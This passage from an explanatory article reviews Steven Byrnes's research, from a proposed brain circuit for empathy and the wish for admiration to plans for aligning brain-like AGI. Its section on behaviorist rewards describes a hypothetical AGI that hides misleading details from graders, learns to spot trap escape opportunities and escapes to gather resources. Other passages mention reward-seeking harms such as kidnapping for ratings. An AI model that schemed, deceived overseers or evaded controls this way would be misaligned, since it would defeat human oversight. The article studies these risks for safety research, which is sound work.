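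If Byrnes is right, learning will remove any empathy that arises by accident, unless something stops it. He had told Millidge's supporters that he would gladly discuss a mechanism that prevented this if someone specified exactly what it was, and a month later he proposed one himself.

### The circuit, step by step

On 22 November 2024, Byrnes posted *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he calls a sketch. In May 2026 he rewrote the middle of it to remove "errors and muddled thinking" and gave some of the parts new names. The basic design stayed the same, but the rewritten version is easier to follow.

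Suppose Zoe is your boss and you get on well with her. She has just read a report you wrote, and she walks up to your desk, says "hey" and smiles.

**Detecting a person.** Byrnes thinks almost all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species, because almost all treat their own kind differently, for example when they mate, fight or huddle together. The detectors in humans respond to cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. They are crude, so they can miss people or react to things that are not people. Zoe's voice and face set them off, and they trigger what he now calls the social attention reflex, by analogy with the startle reflex. Your attention jumps to her involuntarily.

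The social attention reflex can also fire in response to someone who is absent, because of what Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Each predictor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before a certain innate reaction, and can then set off that reaction itself. This is why people get nervous when told there is a spider behind them. Similarly, if a colleague mentions that Zoe is on her way, your social attention reflex can fire before she appears.

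**Finding the concept of pleasure.** Your cortex has sorted your bodily feelings into unlabeled concepts, one of which is roughly pleasure. It has also learned to associate pleasure with smiling, because you have often smiled when pleased. The Steering Subsystem cannot read these concepts, but it has its own innate signal for pleasure. A special short-term predictor, which Byrnes calls an interoceptive concept finder, learns which concepts are active when that signal is on. ("Interoceptive" refers to the sense of one's own bodily state.) He compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool AI researchers use to search for a concept in a neural network's unlabeled activity.

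The finder learns only while you are attending to your own feelings, though it still produces an output at other times. Byrnes explains why with the example of someone reading a novel whose hero is in a rage. The reader's concept of rage is active, but the reader is calm or at most a little annoyed. If the finder learned from such moments, it would gradually lose the connection between the concept and the real feeling.

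**Simulating Zoe's feeling.** The reflex draws your attention to Zoe and briefly cuts off your attention to your own body. Your concepts of feeling no longer have to match your actual state, so they shift to fit your other thoughts, which are now about Zoe. Her smile activates your concept of smiling, which weakly activates your concept of pleasure, and the finder sends a pleasure signal to the Steering Subsystem. A gate lets this signal through only while the reflex is active, so the innate circuits can treat it as information about somebody else without a label for Zoe.

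Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but concedes that even this name may be an overstatement, because you don't have to take Zoe's point of view or share her pleasure. The thought of Zoe only has to bring the idea of pleasure to mind. If you had a headache at the time, the mismatch between her mood and yours would do no harm, because the finder is not learning. In Byrnes's proposal, this keeps the brain from unlearning its reaction to other people's feelings.

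Once you register that Zoe seems pleased, how you feel about it depends on an innate setting that ranges from enemy to friend. If Zoe counts as a friend, her pleasure is rewarding to you and her distress is unpleasant, which amounts to compassion. If she counts as an enemy, her pleasure bothers you and her distress is rewarding, which produces spite and schadenfreude. At the extreme enemy end, the setting triggers a physical attack.

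**Arousal.** You may feel equally warm towards your boss and your neighbour but still care more about your boss's reactions, because more depends on them. Byrnes attributes the difference to a brief jump in physiological arousal when you recognise someone. The jump reflects how much seems to be at stake, and it makes the reward larger or smaller. He draws the circuit as a diagram and gives no equation, but in rough form it comes to

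reward ≈ arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × how pleased the other person seems

where the last two terms can be negative. Zoe is a friend, she is pleased and she is important to you, so all three are positive and you get a substantial reward.

This arousal is your own. If talks with Zoe are usually stressful, a separate predictor that works from sights and sounds will raise it as soon as you see her, whatever her mood. So the Steering Subsystem can receive separate information about what Zoe means for you and how she seems to feel.

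The circuit doesn't detect what Zoe is pleased about. Byrnes first assumed that the wish to be admired would need an extra part, but later decided it would not. When somebody talks to you or stares at you from across the room, your social attention reflex may fire once a second or more, and the person is probably thinking about you at those moments. Most of your rewards therefore come when Zoe is pleased with you, and you learn to want her approval. The predictors extend the effect to times when she is absent, so in the evening you may look forward to impressing her again and start planning the next report.

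A reader asked how the brainstem, which doesn't understand words, could tell that Zoe's "hey" is meant for you. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to. People have innate triggers for attention, such as loud or close sounds, and Zoe has learned how to set them off in others. If the first "hey" fails, she will say it louder, wave or poke you. You can also learn to react to the sound of your name, and she can learn that saying it gets your attention.

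### What follows from the circuit

If social instincts work this way, they can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The Steering Subsystem has innate signals for pain, arousal, body temperature and similar states, but not for saxophones, so it cannot react when you imagine that Zoe is looking at one. Byrnes thinks this restriction matches everyday experience.

The theory also changed his view of whose admiration people want. In June he had said the reward depended on how much you like or admire Tom, but now he says it depends mainly on how much seems to be at stake with Tom. His nine-year-old, for example, worked endlessly to make his parents laugh but hardly cared about a visiting four-year-old who idolised him. Many things can raise the stakes, including innate reactions to a person's height, since a tall person might win a fight. People also often feel that a lot is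 at stake with someone they admire, so the two versions predict similar behaviour in many cases.

Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for admiration often differ in strength within the same person, even though he proposes that one circuit produces both. He explains the difference by when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of the reward from people who are looking at them, and will mainly want to be admired. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern. They may react strongly to someone at the edge of their vision but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, and end up with ordinary compassion and less desire for admiration.

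This explanation could fit almost any mix of the two motives, so the mix that people actually show is weak evidence for it. It does lead to one testable prediction, which is that people with generally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than others do. Byrnes says he hasn't checked this, and that many other things might affect the result.

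A similar circuit could produce the drive to feel feared. It would respond to signs of fear or submission where the first responds to pleasure, and reward you for causing them. Byrnes notes that this version might misfire if you saw a friend submit to a bully who was also threatening you. He suggests switching the circuit off whenever you are afraid.

### What rests on evidence

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the post goes on. He regards the innate detectors, the short-term predictors, and the division of the brain into two subsystems as "rock-solid", although evolutionary psychologists who reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch would disagree. He feels "pretty good" about the claims on attention and simulation. He considers the specific instincts much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

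His guesses about where to find each part show how much remains open:

| Part | Where Byrnes would look |
|---|---|
| Detectors for faces and voices | The superior colliculus for sight, or a neighbouring nucleus, and the inferior colliculus for sound |
| Social attention reflex | One of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, or elsewhere in the hypothalamus |
| Most short-term predictors | The amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens |
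| Interoceptive concept finder | Perhaps the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, with several other candidates |
| Friend-or-enemy setting | Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, probably in the medial hypothalamus |
| Arousal | The locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons |

The first and last rows have the most published research behind them. Morton and Johnson described an innate face detector in 1991, and Clayton and colleagues showed in 2004 that activity in the locus coeruleus can rise and fall within half a second. Byrnes bases the design of the friend-or-enemy setting on an analogy with hunger and fullness, which the hypothalamus handles with two opposed groups of neurons. He cites no experiment that has found the social attention reflex, the concept finder or the gate between them. These parts solve the symbol grounding problem and are the most original in the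 theory, but they have the least direct evidence.

Animal studies offer some support for the idea that innate circuits make helping depend on friendship. Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats free other rats from restraints, but only when they feel friendly towards them. Byrnes points out that his proposed circuit isn't needed to explain this behavior. Rats might make a certain squeak when they are happy, and other rats might simply find it rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to spite rats they hate. His theory treats spite and compassion as products of one mechanism, so a clear finding that rats have only compassion would suggest either that one can exist without the other or that rats use some other mechanism.

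### Objections and gaps

One reader of the sketch favoured a simpler solution, in which innate circuits detect other people's feelings directly from their faces or tone of voice. Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That only counts against a mechanism that depends on faces, and the reader's proposal also includes voices. The reader also suggested that people respond unconsciously to tiny, fleeting expressions. Byrnes replies more convincingly that people quickly learn to notice other things that trigger innate reactions, such as spiders and sudden noises, so it would be odd if they never learned to notice these expressions.

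The same reader worried that the circuit would be too easy to cheat. If the thought "she's happy" is rewarding, people could reward themselves all day by telling themselves that their friends are happy. Byrnes answered that people cannot freely choose their beliefs. Someone at a desk in Boston can't believe they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, and someone who knows Sally is miserable mostly can't believe she is happy, though people do sometimes deceive themselves. He said he could not fully explain why wanting to believe something doesn't have the same effect as believing it, because the explanation involves details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss in public. This is consistent with his policy of holding back anything that might help people build AGI sooner, but readers cannot check this part of his answer.

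Another reader asked why people don't avoid thinking about a friend in pain if the thought is unpleasant. Byrnes agreed that they sometimes do, for instance when they burn out in jobs with traumatised people or stop seeing a friend who always complains. It is harder to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Byrnes had no answer to this in the 2024 post, and took it up a year later in his work on what he calls Sympathy Reward.

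The largest gap Byrnes identifies is that he doesn't know how the brain computes the friend-or-enemy setting. The same feeling in another person can lead to compassion or cruelty depending on this setting. He suggests that people who bring you good things drift towards "friend", so someone who feeds you when you are hungry moves slightly in that direction, but he expects many other circuits to contribute. This is a serious omission for anyone who hopes to copy human kindness into a machine.

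Byrnes proposes testing the theory with one fairly simple experiment, which is to find an innate detector such as the one for faces, trace where its signals go, and study each destination as a candidate for the social attention reflex. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups, each with its own particular role, and researchers have not yet measured most of them. Several academic teams are slowly working through them, but Byrnes fears he will eventually need an answer that the literature doesn't contain.

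He hopes that connectomics, the mapping of all the neurons in a brain and their connections, will speed this up. Byrnes thinks a complete map of a mouse brain is years rather than decades away, and that with enough money, researchers could map a human brain before anyone builds AGI. Such a map would be very useful for tracing where the face detector's signals go. It would be less useful for finding out what an unfamiliar cell group does with those signals, since that also depends on how the cells behave in a living animal. Human cells matter most here because the wish to be admired may not exist in rodents.

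### "It was a banner year!"

In his 2024 review, Byrnes calls the year "a banner year". He started it with one doubtful example of a social instinct and ended it with a proposed mechanism that covered several. He was surprised that compassion and spite turned out to be related to the wish for admiration. He says many details are still hazy, but calls the result great progress on the big picture.

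This seems fair judged by the two obstacles he had named, since he now had a worked example and an account of how a brain might implement it. But his standard for a full answer was pseudocode that fits everyday behaviour, evolution and the neurons. The circuit fits many everyday observations, though he chose most of them himself, and he gives plausible evolutionary reasons for its parts. For the neurons, he mainly has a list of places to look. In terms of his 2022 plan, he had a theory worth matching to the literature but was no closer to the experiments that could decide whether it is true.

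His first decision for 2025 was to put the project on hold. While focusing on neuroscience, he had built up a large backlog of questions about AGI itself, including what the reward function of a brain-like AGI should look like, how developers should train and test such a system, and what they should do with it once they have it. He wanted to return to these questions with his new understanding of social instincts. He expected to go back to neuroscience afterwards, but only once he had thought hard about what he wanted from it for AGI safety, so that he would work on the right questions.

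He also planned to keep up with the rest of the field, including work on today's AI models, though he considers that neither his main interest nor his strength. He would continue teaching and outreach, and in the spring he would probably turn some blog posts into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal. A commenter liked the idea of a paper and suggested leaving out the part about friendly AI, since the rest could stand on its own as a theory of cognition.

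## The 2025 review: from neuroscience to alignment plans

By the start of 2025, Byrnes thought more neuroscience would bring him diminishing returns, so he turned to technical alignment, the engineering problem of giving an AI the motives its designers intend. Progress was slower, and in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* he compares his 2024 research to zipping down a street and his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud.

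Byrnes gives three reasons in a footnote for finding alignment so much harder than neuroscience. Neuroscientists have already collected plenty of experimental evidence, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI because none exists. Questions about the brain must have answers, whereas there may be no way to align a brain-like AGI. In neuroscience, he is usually confused about one small thing surrounded by many that he thinks he understands, but he does not yet have that surrounding knowledge in alignment.

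These conditions also make it harder to find out that an idea is wrong. A published result can contradict a theory about the hypothalamus, but someone has to think of the flaw in a plan for a machine that no one has built. To keep his spirits up, Byrnes kept a list of things he learned in 2025, which he says got pretty long.

He sorts the year's work into eight "thrusts":

| Thrust | What he did |
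|---|---|
| A. Strategy | Tried to find out why he disagrees with more optimistic safety researchers; gave up on scenarios with many competing AGIs |
| B. Reward functions | Looked for reward functions that would not produce a ruthless optimiser |
| C. Social instincts | Wrote three follow-ups to the 2024 sketch |
| D. Continual learning | Asked whether good desires would survive as an AGI keeps learning |
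| E. Other neuroscience | Spent a week on heritability, answered a blogger's theory of innate drives and published his to-do list for others to pick up |
| F. Economics | Argued with economists who dismiss superintelligence, apparently without changing any minds |
| G. Miscellany | Asked readers whether inscrutable AI was always inevitable, and reviewed a book |
| H. Outreach | Gave two podcast interviews, revised his standard talk and started a newsletter |

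Thrust A led to "Foom & Doom", a pair of posts on why Byrnes expects AGI to arrive suddenly and be hard to align. The follow-ups in thrust C include two on social drives. The neuroscience paper he had planned for the spring is not on the list.

### Plan Type 1: planting a desire

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two possible kinds of solution in mind. In what he now calls Plan Type 1, developers set an AGI's desires directly, for instance so that it wants to obey the law or invent a better solar cell. In Plan Type 2, they give it a reward function based on human social instincts and let its desires develop from there. These are roughly the "controlled" and "social-instinct" AGIs of his introductory series.

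He described a version of the first idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), which begins with the moon. Imagine that the person you most admire tells you the moon is awesome, and that you are young or impressionable enough to be completely won over. You would gaze at the moon more often, perhaps collect moon-themed trading cards, and strongly oppose a supervillain who planned to blow it up. Byrnes thinks this happens because your brain now gives the concept "moon" a high valence, and thoughts get their valence from their parts. In his simplified model, the appeal of a moon poster is a weighted average:

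valence(moon poster on the wall) ≈ w₁ × valence(moon) + w₂ × valence(poster on the wall) + …

The weights depend on how you are thinking about the poster. Changing one number, the valence of "moon", therefore changes your attitude to everything that involves the moon. People call things like the moon good or bad all the time, though Byrnes notes that this makes little sense, since the moon is neither an action nor a state of the world. He thinks the ability is built into the brain's learning algorithm.

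The plan is to do the same to an AGI, with "human flourishing" in place of the moon:

1. Developers train the AGI as if they cared only about its abilities, until it has learned what people mean by "human flourishing". They have to reach this point before it is willing and able to resist them.
2. They look for the concept in its unlabeled model of the world. They could let it watch YouTube, for example, and record which neurons are active when somebody says the words.
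3. They check that these neurons stand for human flourishing and not for a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. For this they study when else the neurons are active and what they connect to.
4. They edit the part of the system that assigns valence, so that this concept gets an extremely high value. To be safe, they might set everything else to zero.
5. They let the AGI learn again which other things are useful. Otherwise it might neglect to recharge its batteries. Useful things would acquire some valence from the goal they serve, but Byrnes expects it to be less than the goal itself has.

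Byrnes does not know what the AGI would do next. He called the plan the least bad one he knew of, and said it was more or less what he would propose if someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm the next day. His colleague Seth Herd was more enthusiastic. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), Herd picked it as one of two plans that stood out for being specific and practical, and thought it deserved more attention.

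Developers might prefer an AGI that wants to be helpful and accept correction, but Byrnes sees a practical obstacle to giving it that desire. To find the right neurons, they would have to observe the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they could not distinguish sincerity from pretense. "Human flourishing" is easier to locate because people can display it in front of the AGI.

An AGI with this desire might also be tempted to fool itself into believing that humans are flourishing when they aren't. Byrnes thinks it would not, because it would judge that plan by its current values, and by those values the plan is bad. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not try to convince themselves that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. One reader of the mediocre-alignment post replied that people do this constantly. Some bodybuilders inject oil to imitate muscle, and people who say they value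 harmony often just avoid conflict, which makes real harmony less likely. Byrnes questioned whether bodybuilding is about having real muscle, since people have all kinds of motives. That may be right about bodybuilders, but the harmony example is harder to dismiss. It suggests that an agent can sincerely pursue a poor substitute for what it values because it never had a precise idea of the real thing.

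### Desires that rest on changing concepts

Byrnes's main worry about Plan Type 1 is that an AGI will keep learning after its developers have planted the desire. In his August 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he distinguishes two kinds of learning. Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your model of the world but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives you a new desire. Developers could limit the learning that changes an AGI's desires, but they could not stop the AGI from learning how the world works, because it would then get nothing important done.

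The first kind is enough to cause problems. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the AGI learns more. These associations can also conflict in unfamiliar situations, a problem that safety researchers call "concept extrapolation". Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflict with the rest. New technology will produce much stranger cases.

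A person in such a situation would think it over, notice how each option felt, and reach an opinion. Byrnes can only guess what the AGI would do, because that depends on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing until a competitor overtakes it. Or it might drop the old concept and build new ones, which would start with no valence and leave it indifferent to people.

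He thinks people underestimate this danger because they are under the illusion that the concept of "human flourishing" extends smoothly to new cases on its own. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good", so when you ask whether some odd future counts as flourishing, you are asking whether it seems good to you, and you draw on your innate reactions and all of your moral judgment to answer. An AGI without human-like instincts would have only the bundle of associations.

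One could object that language models already judge sensibly whether strange science-fiction scenarios are examples of human flourishing. Byrnes says these scenarios are not really new to the models, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A commenter took the objection further, arguing that people get much of their morality from culture and explicit reasoning (utilitarianism, for example), and that a model such as Claude can reason about unfamiliar cases using intuitions from its training. Byrnes thought about this for several days and wrote that he might have been looking at the illusion "kinda wrong". He agreed that today's LLMs are basically fine, but does not expect future AGI to learn by imitation as they do.

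Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by finding concepts so precise that they would keep their meaning whatever the AGI learned. Byrnes does not rule this out, but he knows of no concept that is precise in every future the AGI could bring about, safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world from other AGIs. He expects failures of concept extrapolation to be blatant, but calls this "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it". In the 2025 review he is still confused about the subject and doubts whether he stands by everything he wrote on it that year. He is also unnerved that no agent has ever had motives like those the plan would create.

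### Plan Type 2: borrowing human instincts

Plan Type 2 avoids part of this problem, because an AGI with something like human social instincts could consult its own reactions to new situations, as people do. Byrnes also still regards kind people as an existence proof for this plan. In a footnote to *My AGI safety research*, he adds that if humans can build a system that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too. If humans can't, he says, "we're screwed no matter what".

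Byrnes's biggest concern is that the instincts may have good effects only in human conditions. People think at human speed, live among other people and rarely have enough power to ignore everyone else. An AGI might need similar conditions for as long as it runs, not just a humanlike childhood during training. He fears that developers cannot provide these conditions.

In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a reader argued that people behave well largely because they depend on each other and because others usually catch and punish them when they behave badly. The reader cited the colonisation of Africa as a case where those checks were missing and the results were terrible. Byrnes agreed, and said he cites human kindness to show that it is possible and makes no claim about how common it is. He had once asked a chatbot for exceptions to the saying that absolute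 power corrupts absolutely. It listed Marcus Aurelius, Ashoka, Cincinnatus, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Nelson Mandela, but he said he didn't know much about any of them.

The exchange makes the existence proof look weaker. Kind people show that a brain with these instincts can care about others, but they are little evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, which is the case that matters for AGI. Even the rulers on the chatbot's list grew old, needed allies and thought no faster than their subjects. Byrnes calls both plans a "hacky mess", but he thinks Plan Type 2 is probably the better choice if AGIs are conscious or end up as humanity's successors, though he isn't sure.

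### Lying and getting caught lying

Byrnes is proudest of his work on thrust B. Its central idea is the behaviorist reward function, which depends only on a system's outward behavior and the state of the world. He named it after behaviorism, the school of psychology caricatured as refusing to discuss thoughts and feelings. Behaviorist rewards include a point for winning a game and a score from a model trained on human ratings of chatbot answers.

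*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025) argues that any powerful RL agent trained with such a reward function will eventually scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Byrnes had worked out the argument in February in *Self-dialogue*, a conversation with himself five times as long.

Suppose a lab trains an AGI to write excellent scientific papers and subtracts reward for misleading the people who grade them. The code can subtract reward only if a grader notices, so in practice it penalizes the AGI for getting caught lying. At first the AGI leaves out a minor detail, nobody objects, and it gets its full reward. Later it leaves out something more important, or describes its methods in a way that is hard to check. Each success teaches it that breaking the rules unnoticed is good.

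The same lesson applies to larger schemes, such as escaping onto the internet. An escaped copy of the AGI could gather money and computing power, run extra experiments and hire human ghostwriters, all of which would make for better papers. Byrnes claims only that the AGI would escape if it was sure of getting away with it, not that it will get the chance. He compares it to a small child who loves climbing hills and says he wants to go to outer space. Stopping the child from wanting to go is very hard, even though keeping him out of space is easy.

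One remedy is to set traps, such as a fake opportunity to escape, and punish the AGI when it falls for them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the AGI wants. If guards catch a prisoner trying to escape and punish him harshly, he still wants to be free. If a riot later kills the guards and leaves the front door open, he will walk out rather than wait in his cell for the police. He has learned which attempts fail, and the AGI would likewise learn to recognise traps.

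Byrnes also does not expect simplicity to lead the AGI to settle on "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". RL systems already learn exceptions when these help to predict reward. For example, MuZero could learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections in the comments. He first argued that developers reward an AI for what it did over some limited period, so it should learn to value sneaky power-seeking only if this increases its reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that brain-like agents can plan far beyond the period they were trained on, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Shah also thought that AI assistants could help supervise the training. They would only have to be good enough that the AGI could not systematically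 exploit them, and Shah accused Byrnes of assuming that the AGI had no weaknesses while its supervisors had many. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid counterargument to what he had written and revised the passage, but he still doubts the approach for other reasons.

The argument is therefore most convincing for the AGI Byrnes has in mind, which plans years ahead and gets its abilities from RL. He thinks it would also apply to future LLMs if most of their competence came from RL. It is less convincing as a claim that every behaviorist reward must fail, because the argument depends on how often the AGI misbehaves without being penalised and how widely it generalises from those cases.

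### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward function that also depends on what the system is thinking. He believes that human social instincts work this way, since the thought of a friend in pain is unpleasant even when nobody is watching. But such rewards are not automatically safe. He thinks that curiosity, one of the few examples in the RL literature, makes alignment harder. A reader pointed out that an AGI might also learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity, just as it learned to hide its behaviour. Byrnes partly agreed. He had already said that the post's main weakness was the lack of a detailed account of when his argument fails for these rewards.

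He collected his ideas about such rewards in *Reward Function Design*, a "starter pack" from December 2025. He illustrates one of them, which he calls generalisation upstream of the reward, with the earlier example of a spider that you know about but cannot see. If only visible spiders produced a negative reward, closing your eyes would make you feel better, and you would soon learn to do it. The short-term predictors prevent this because they can trigger a real negative reward when you merely think of a spider. The same mechanism lets you feel bad about a friend who is far away.

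Byrnes still thinks an AGI needs desires about the future, but he wants to combine them with desires about what happens along the way. In his example, an AI scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips in the end and whether humans will remain in control. The word "remain" is important because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could overthrow them now and restore them later.

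One reader of the sculpting post doubted that desires about what happens along the way would restrain a very capable AGI. If the fastest way to work leads through a passage that smells awful, you can wear a mask, and your dislike of the smell gives you no reason to reject it. An AGI with long-term goals might find similar ways around these desires. Byrnes later listed a version of this danger among the possible failures of Plan Type 2 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

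### Too much learning, or too little

Sculpting, Byrnes's word for how reward shapes desires over time, connects the two plans. The longer it goes on, the more closely an agent's desires match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. If part of the reward comes from human feedback, a thoroughly sculpted AGI might kidnap people's families to get better ratings, a problem Byrnes calls over-sculpting.

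Developers could prevent it by stopping the process early, but then they risk under-sculpting. The AGI's desires would no longer adjust when its concepts changed, and they would depend on what it happened to learn before the process stopped. Byrnes places Plan Type 1 at this end because its developers plant a desire and then keep reward from reshaping it. An agent that simply maximises its reward is at the opposite end. Plan Type 2 falls in between because he thinks human social instincts allow some updates and block others.

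He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would save 100,000 people from catching HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien so distant that neither could ever affect the other by ordinary means. Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse every day, and by day ten the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer, even though nobody would ever know.

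An AGI with a behaviorist reward function also gets a series of chances to do worse and worse things unseen, and it learns to take them. Byrnes says the difference is that he would feel bad thinking about the dead aliens even if nobody found out. This is odd on his own theory, since he has never met the aliens, and they might have no faces and speak by gurgling. He answers that the predictor that recognises people also responds to just the thought of them. Like the concept finder in his 2024 circuit, it learns only at certain times, in this case while real people are present, so the brain doesn't unlearn its compassion for absent people.

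Several readers thought this was too flattering to humans. One guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and another noted that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes accepted that callousness is common but thinks it needs no special explanation. He is puzzled instead by why compassion exists at all, because an RL agent is indifferent by default to anything its reward function ignores, just as he doesn't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

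Stopping all updates after a fixed time would not be enough to copy this. Machine-learning engineers often stop training early to keep a model from fitting noise, but that works if the system learns the right thing first and the flaws later. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's annoyance at being misled is easy to observe, so developers who stopped early would stop after the wrong lesson. They need to block particular updates in particular situations, and he does not know which.

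An AGI might also block updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, much as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. This is good if the AGI's desires are already good, but it's a problem if its developers still need to correct them.

One reader liked the new terms but thought they wrongly suggested a happy medium, since an AGI could have both problems at once. Discovering that his two plans were points on one spectrum didn't help Byrnes much, and he writes that he "kinda think[s] the whole spectrum stinks".

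### The call for a new field

*We need a field of Reward Function Design*, also from December 2025 and based on a five-minute talk, asks others to join the work. Byrnes points out that a reward function is a tiny part of an RL agent's code but has an enormous effect on what the agent does. If you gave AlphaZero a point for losing at Reversi instead of winning, it would become superb at losing. He says a 300-page RL textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He thinks neuroscience neglects innate drives in the same way.

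He criticises the reward proposals of several well-known researchers, including David Silver, Rich Sutton and Yann LeCun, as cursory and flawed. But he gives them credit for having proposals, because most people trying to build such agents have none.

The post also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A person needs little instruction and some practice, while self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and five billion dollars. A commenter replied that engineers designed roads and cars for humans, who also bring years of everyday experience to their first lesson, so better reward functions don't explain the gap. Byrnes said he had never claimed that they did. He thinks a quite simple reward function could produce a superintelligence, but not one that cares about people.

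The commenter then suggested that their real disagreement was about how much reward design can achieve. In the commenter's view, no single reward can be a stable solution by itself, because a capable system heavily optimised for one number will tend towards extreme solutions, however cleverly developers define that number. Developers would also need to get the training data, constraints, monitoring and balance between several objectives right.

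Byrnes accepts part of this. Replying to a similar comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he agreed that developers must design the reward function and the training environment together. But he thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function, and that every reward function in the RL literature so far is bad in this sense. The AGI will also end up in the real world, which programmers can't design and which will keep training it.

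The objection is strongest against an agent that fully maximises its reward. People don't do this. Many refuse an addictive drug that their innate reward function would rate highly. So a single reward signal need not lead to the extremes the commenter fears if something limits how far it shapes the agent's desires. But such limits bring back the dangers of under-sculpting, and Byrnes has no reward function that avoids both problems.

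Another reader asked about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants from their behavior. Byrnes said a new field should have room for many approaches but doubted this one would help with the problems that worry him. The AI would first have to identify which parts of its unlabeled world-model represent a human or what the human wants, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

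A later comment on *Reward Function Design* claimed to have a satisfactory answer already. It proposed adding a formula for risk aversion on top of an AI's existing reward function. In its standard form this is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a larger α makes the agent more cautious. The formula gives each extra unit of w less value than the last, so it discourages reckless gambles. But more of w is still always better. If the existing reward misses lies that nobody catches, so does the new one, and an AGI that is certain of getting away with a lie takes no gamble by telling it.

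### Still in the mud

At the end of 2025, Byrnes described himself as still "in the waist-deep mud", though in a noticeably different part of it than a year earlier. He had no plan he believed in, but he was confused about fewer things and thought he had better terms for those that still confused him. He compared himself to a blind man who has poked many parts of an elephant and may be starting to get an idea of the whole.

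Byrnes kept the same plan for 2026 as for 2025, which was to solve technical alignment for brain-like AGI or prove that no solution exists, or at least make progress towards one or the other. A solution would include pseudocode for the reward function and training environment. It would also have to identify which parts developers could test in advance, and fit into a sensible and ethical strategy for what to do with the AGI. He did not say what a proof of impossibility would look like, and it is hard to imagine one while nobody knows the AGI's algorithm.

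His two immediate tasks were to return to continual learning, going down to the foundations of ethics if necessary, and to work out what would happen if someone built an AGI with something like human social instincts. His answer to the second question in December 2025 was "Sorry, I don't know yet!", although he had spent years preparing to answer it.

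## What an AGI with human-like social drives might do

At the end of 2025, Byrnes had a proposed circuit for human social instincts but couldn't say whether an AGI with something like it would be safe. His fullest answer so far is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a very long post from 8 July 2026 based on about four months' work. He calls it a "big interconnected mess of thoughts and ideas" and asks readers to push back. It starts with how social drives affect people, which he had described in two posts in 2025.

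### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes's 2024 circuit reacts to how another person seems to feel. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts the occasions when it fires by whether your brain treats that person as a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you at the time. This gives four kinds of reward, shown here with an everyday example of each:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
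|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you are glad to hear that a friend has got over an illness | Approval Reward: you realise that a confusing remark someone important made to you an hour ago was a compliment |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy hearing that a rival missed her flight | Provocation Reward: you needle an opponent and enjoy watching him lose his temper |

The reward can also be negative, so a friend's suffering or contempt hurts. Byrnes thinks that if you listed every thought that ever set off the circuit in one person's life, the list would fall into loose clusters. The boxes are his names for those clusters, not separate circuits in the brain.

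Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy. Byrnes thinks it also supports much of morality, since people reason about principles such as preventing suffering partly by noticing how the thought of suffering feels. But because that thought is unpleasant, people also have a reason to look away. They can avoid the sufferer, or come to see that person as an enemy, as unimportant, as not quite a person, or as actually doing fine. In 2024 Byrnes could not explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He now thinks Approval Reward is part of the reason, because people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate people whom others would admire. Anxiety can also keep people's attention on a problem against their will, and love and a general interest in other people may help too.

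Sympathy also gives people some motive to make others happy against their wishes, for example by slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Most people don't want to do this, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward.

### Approval and pride

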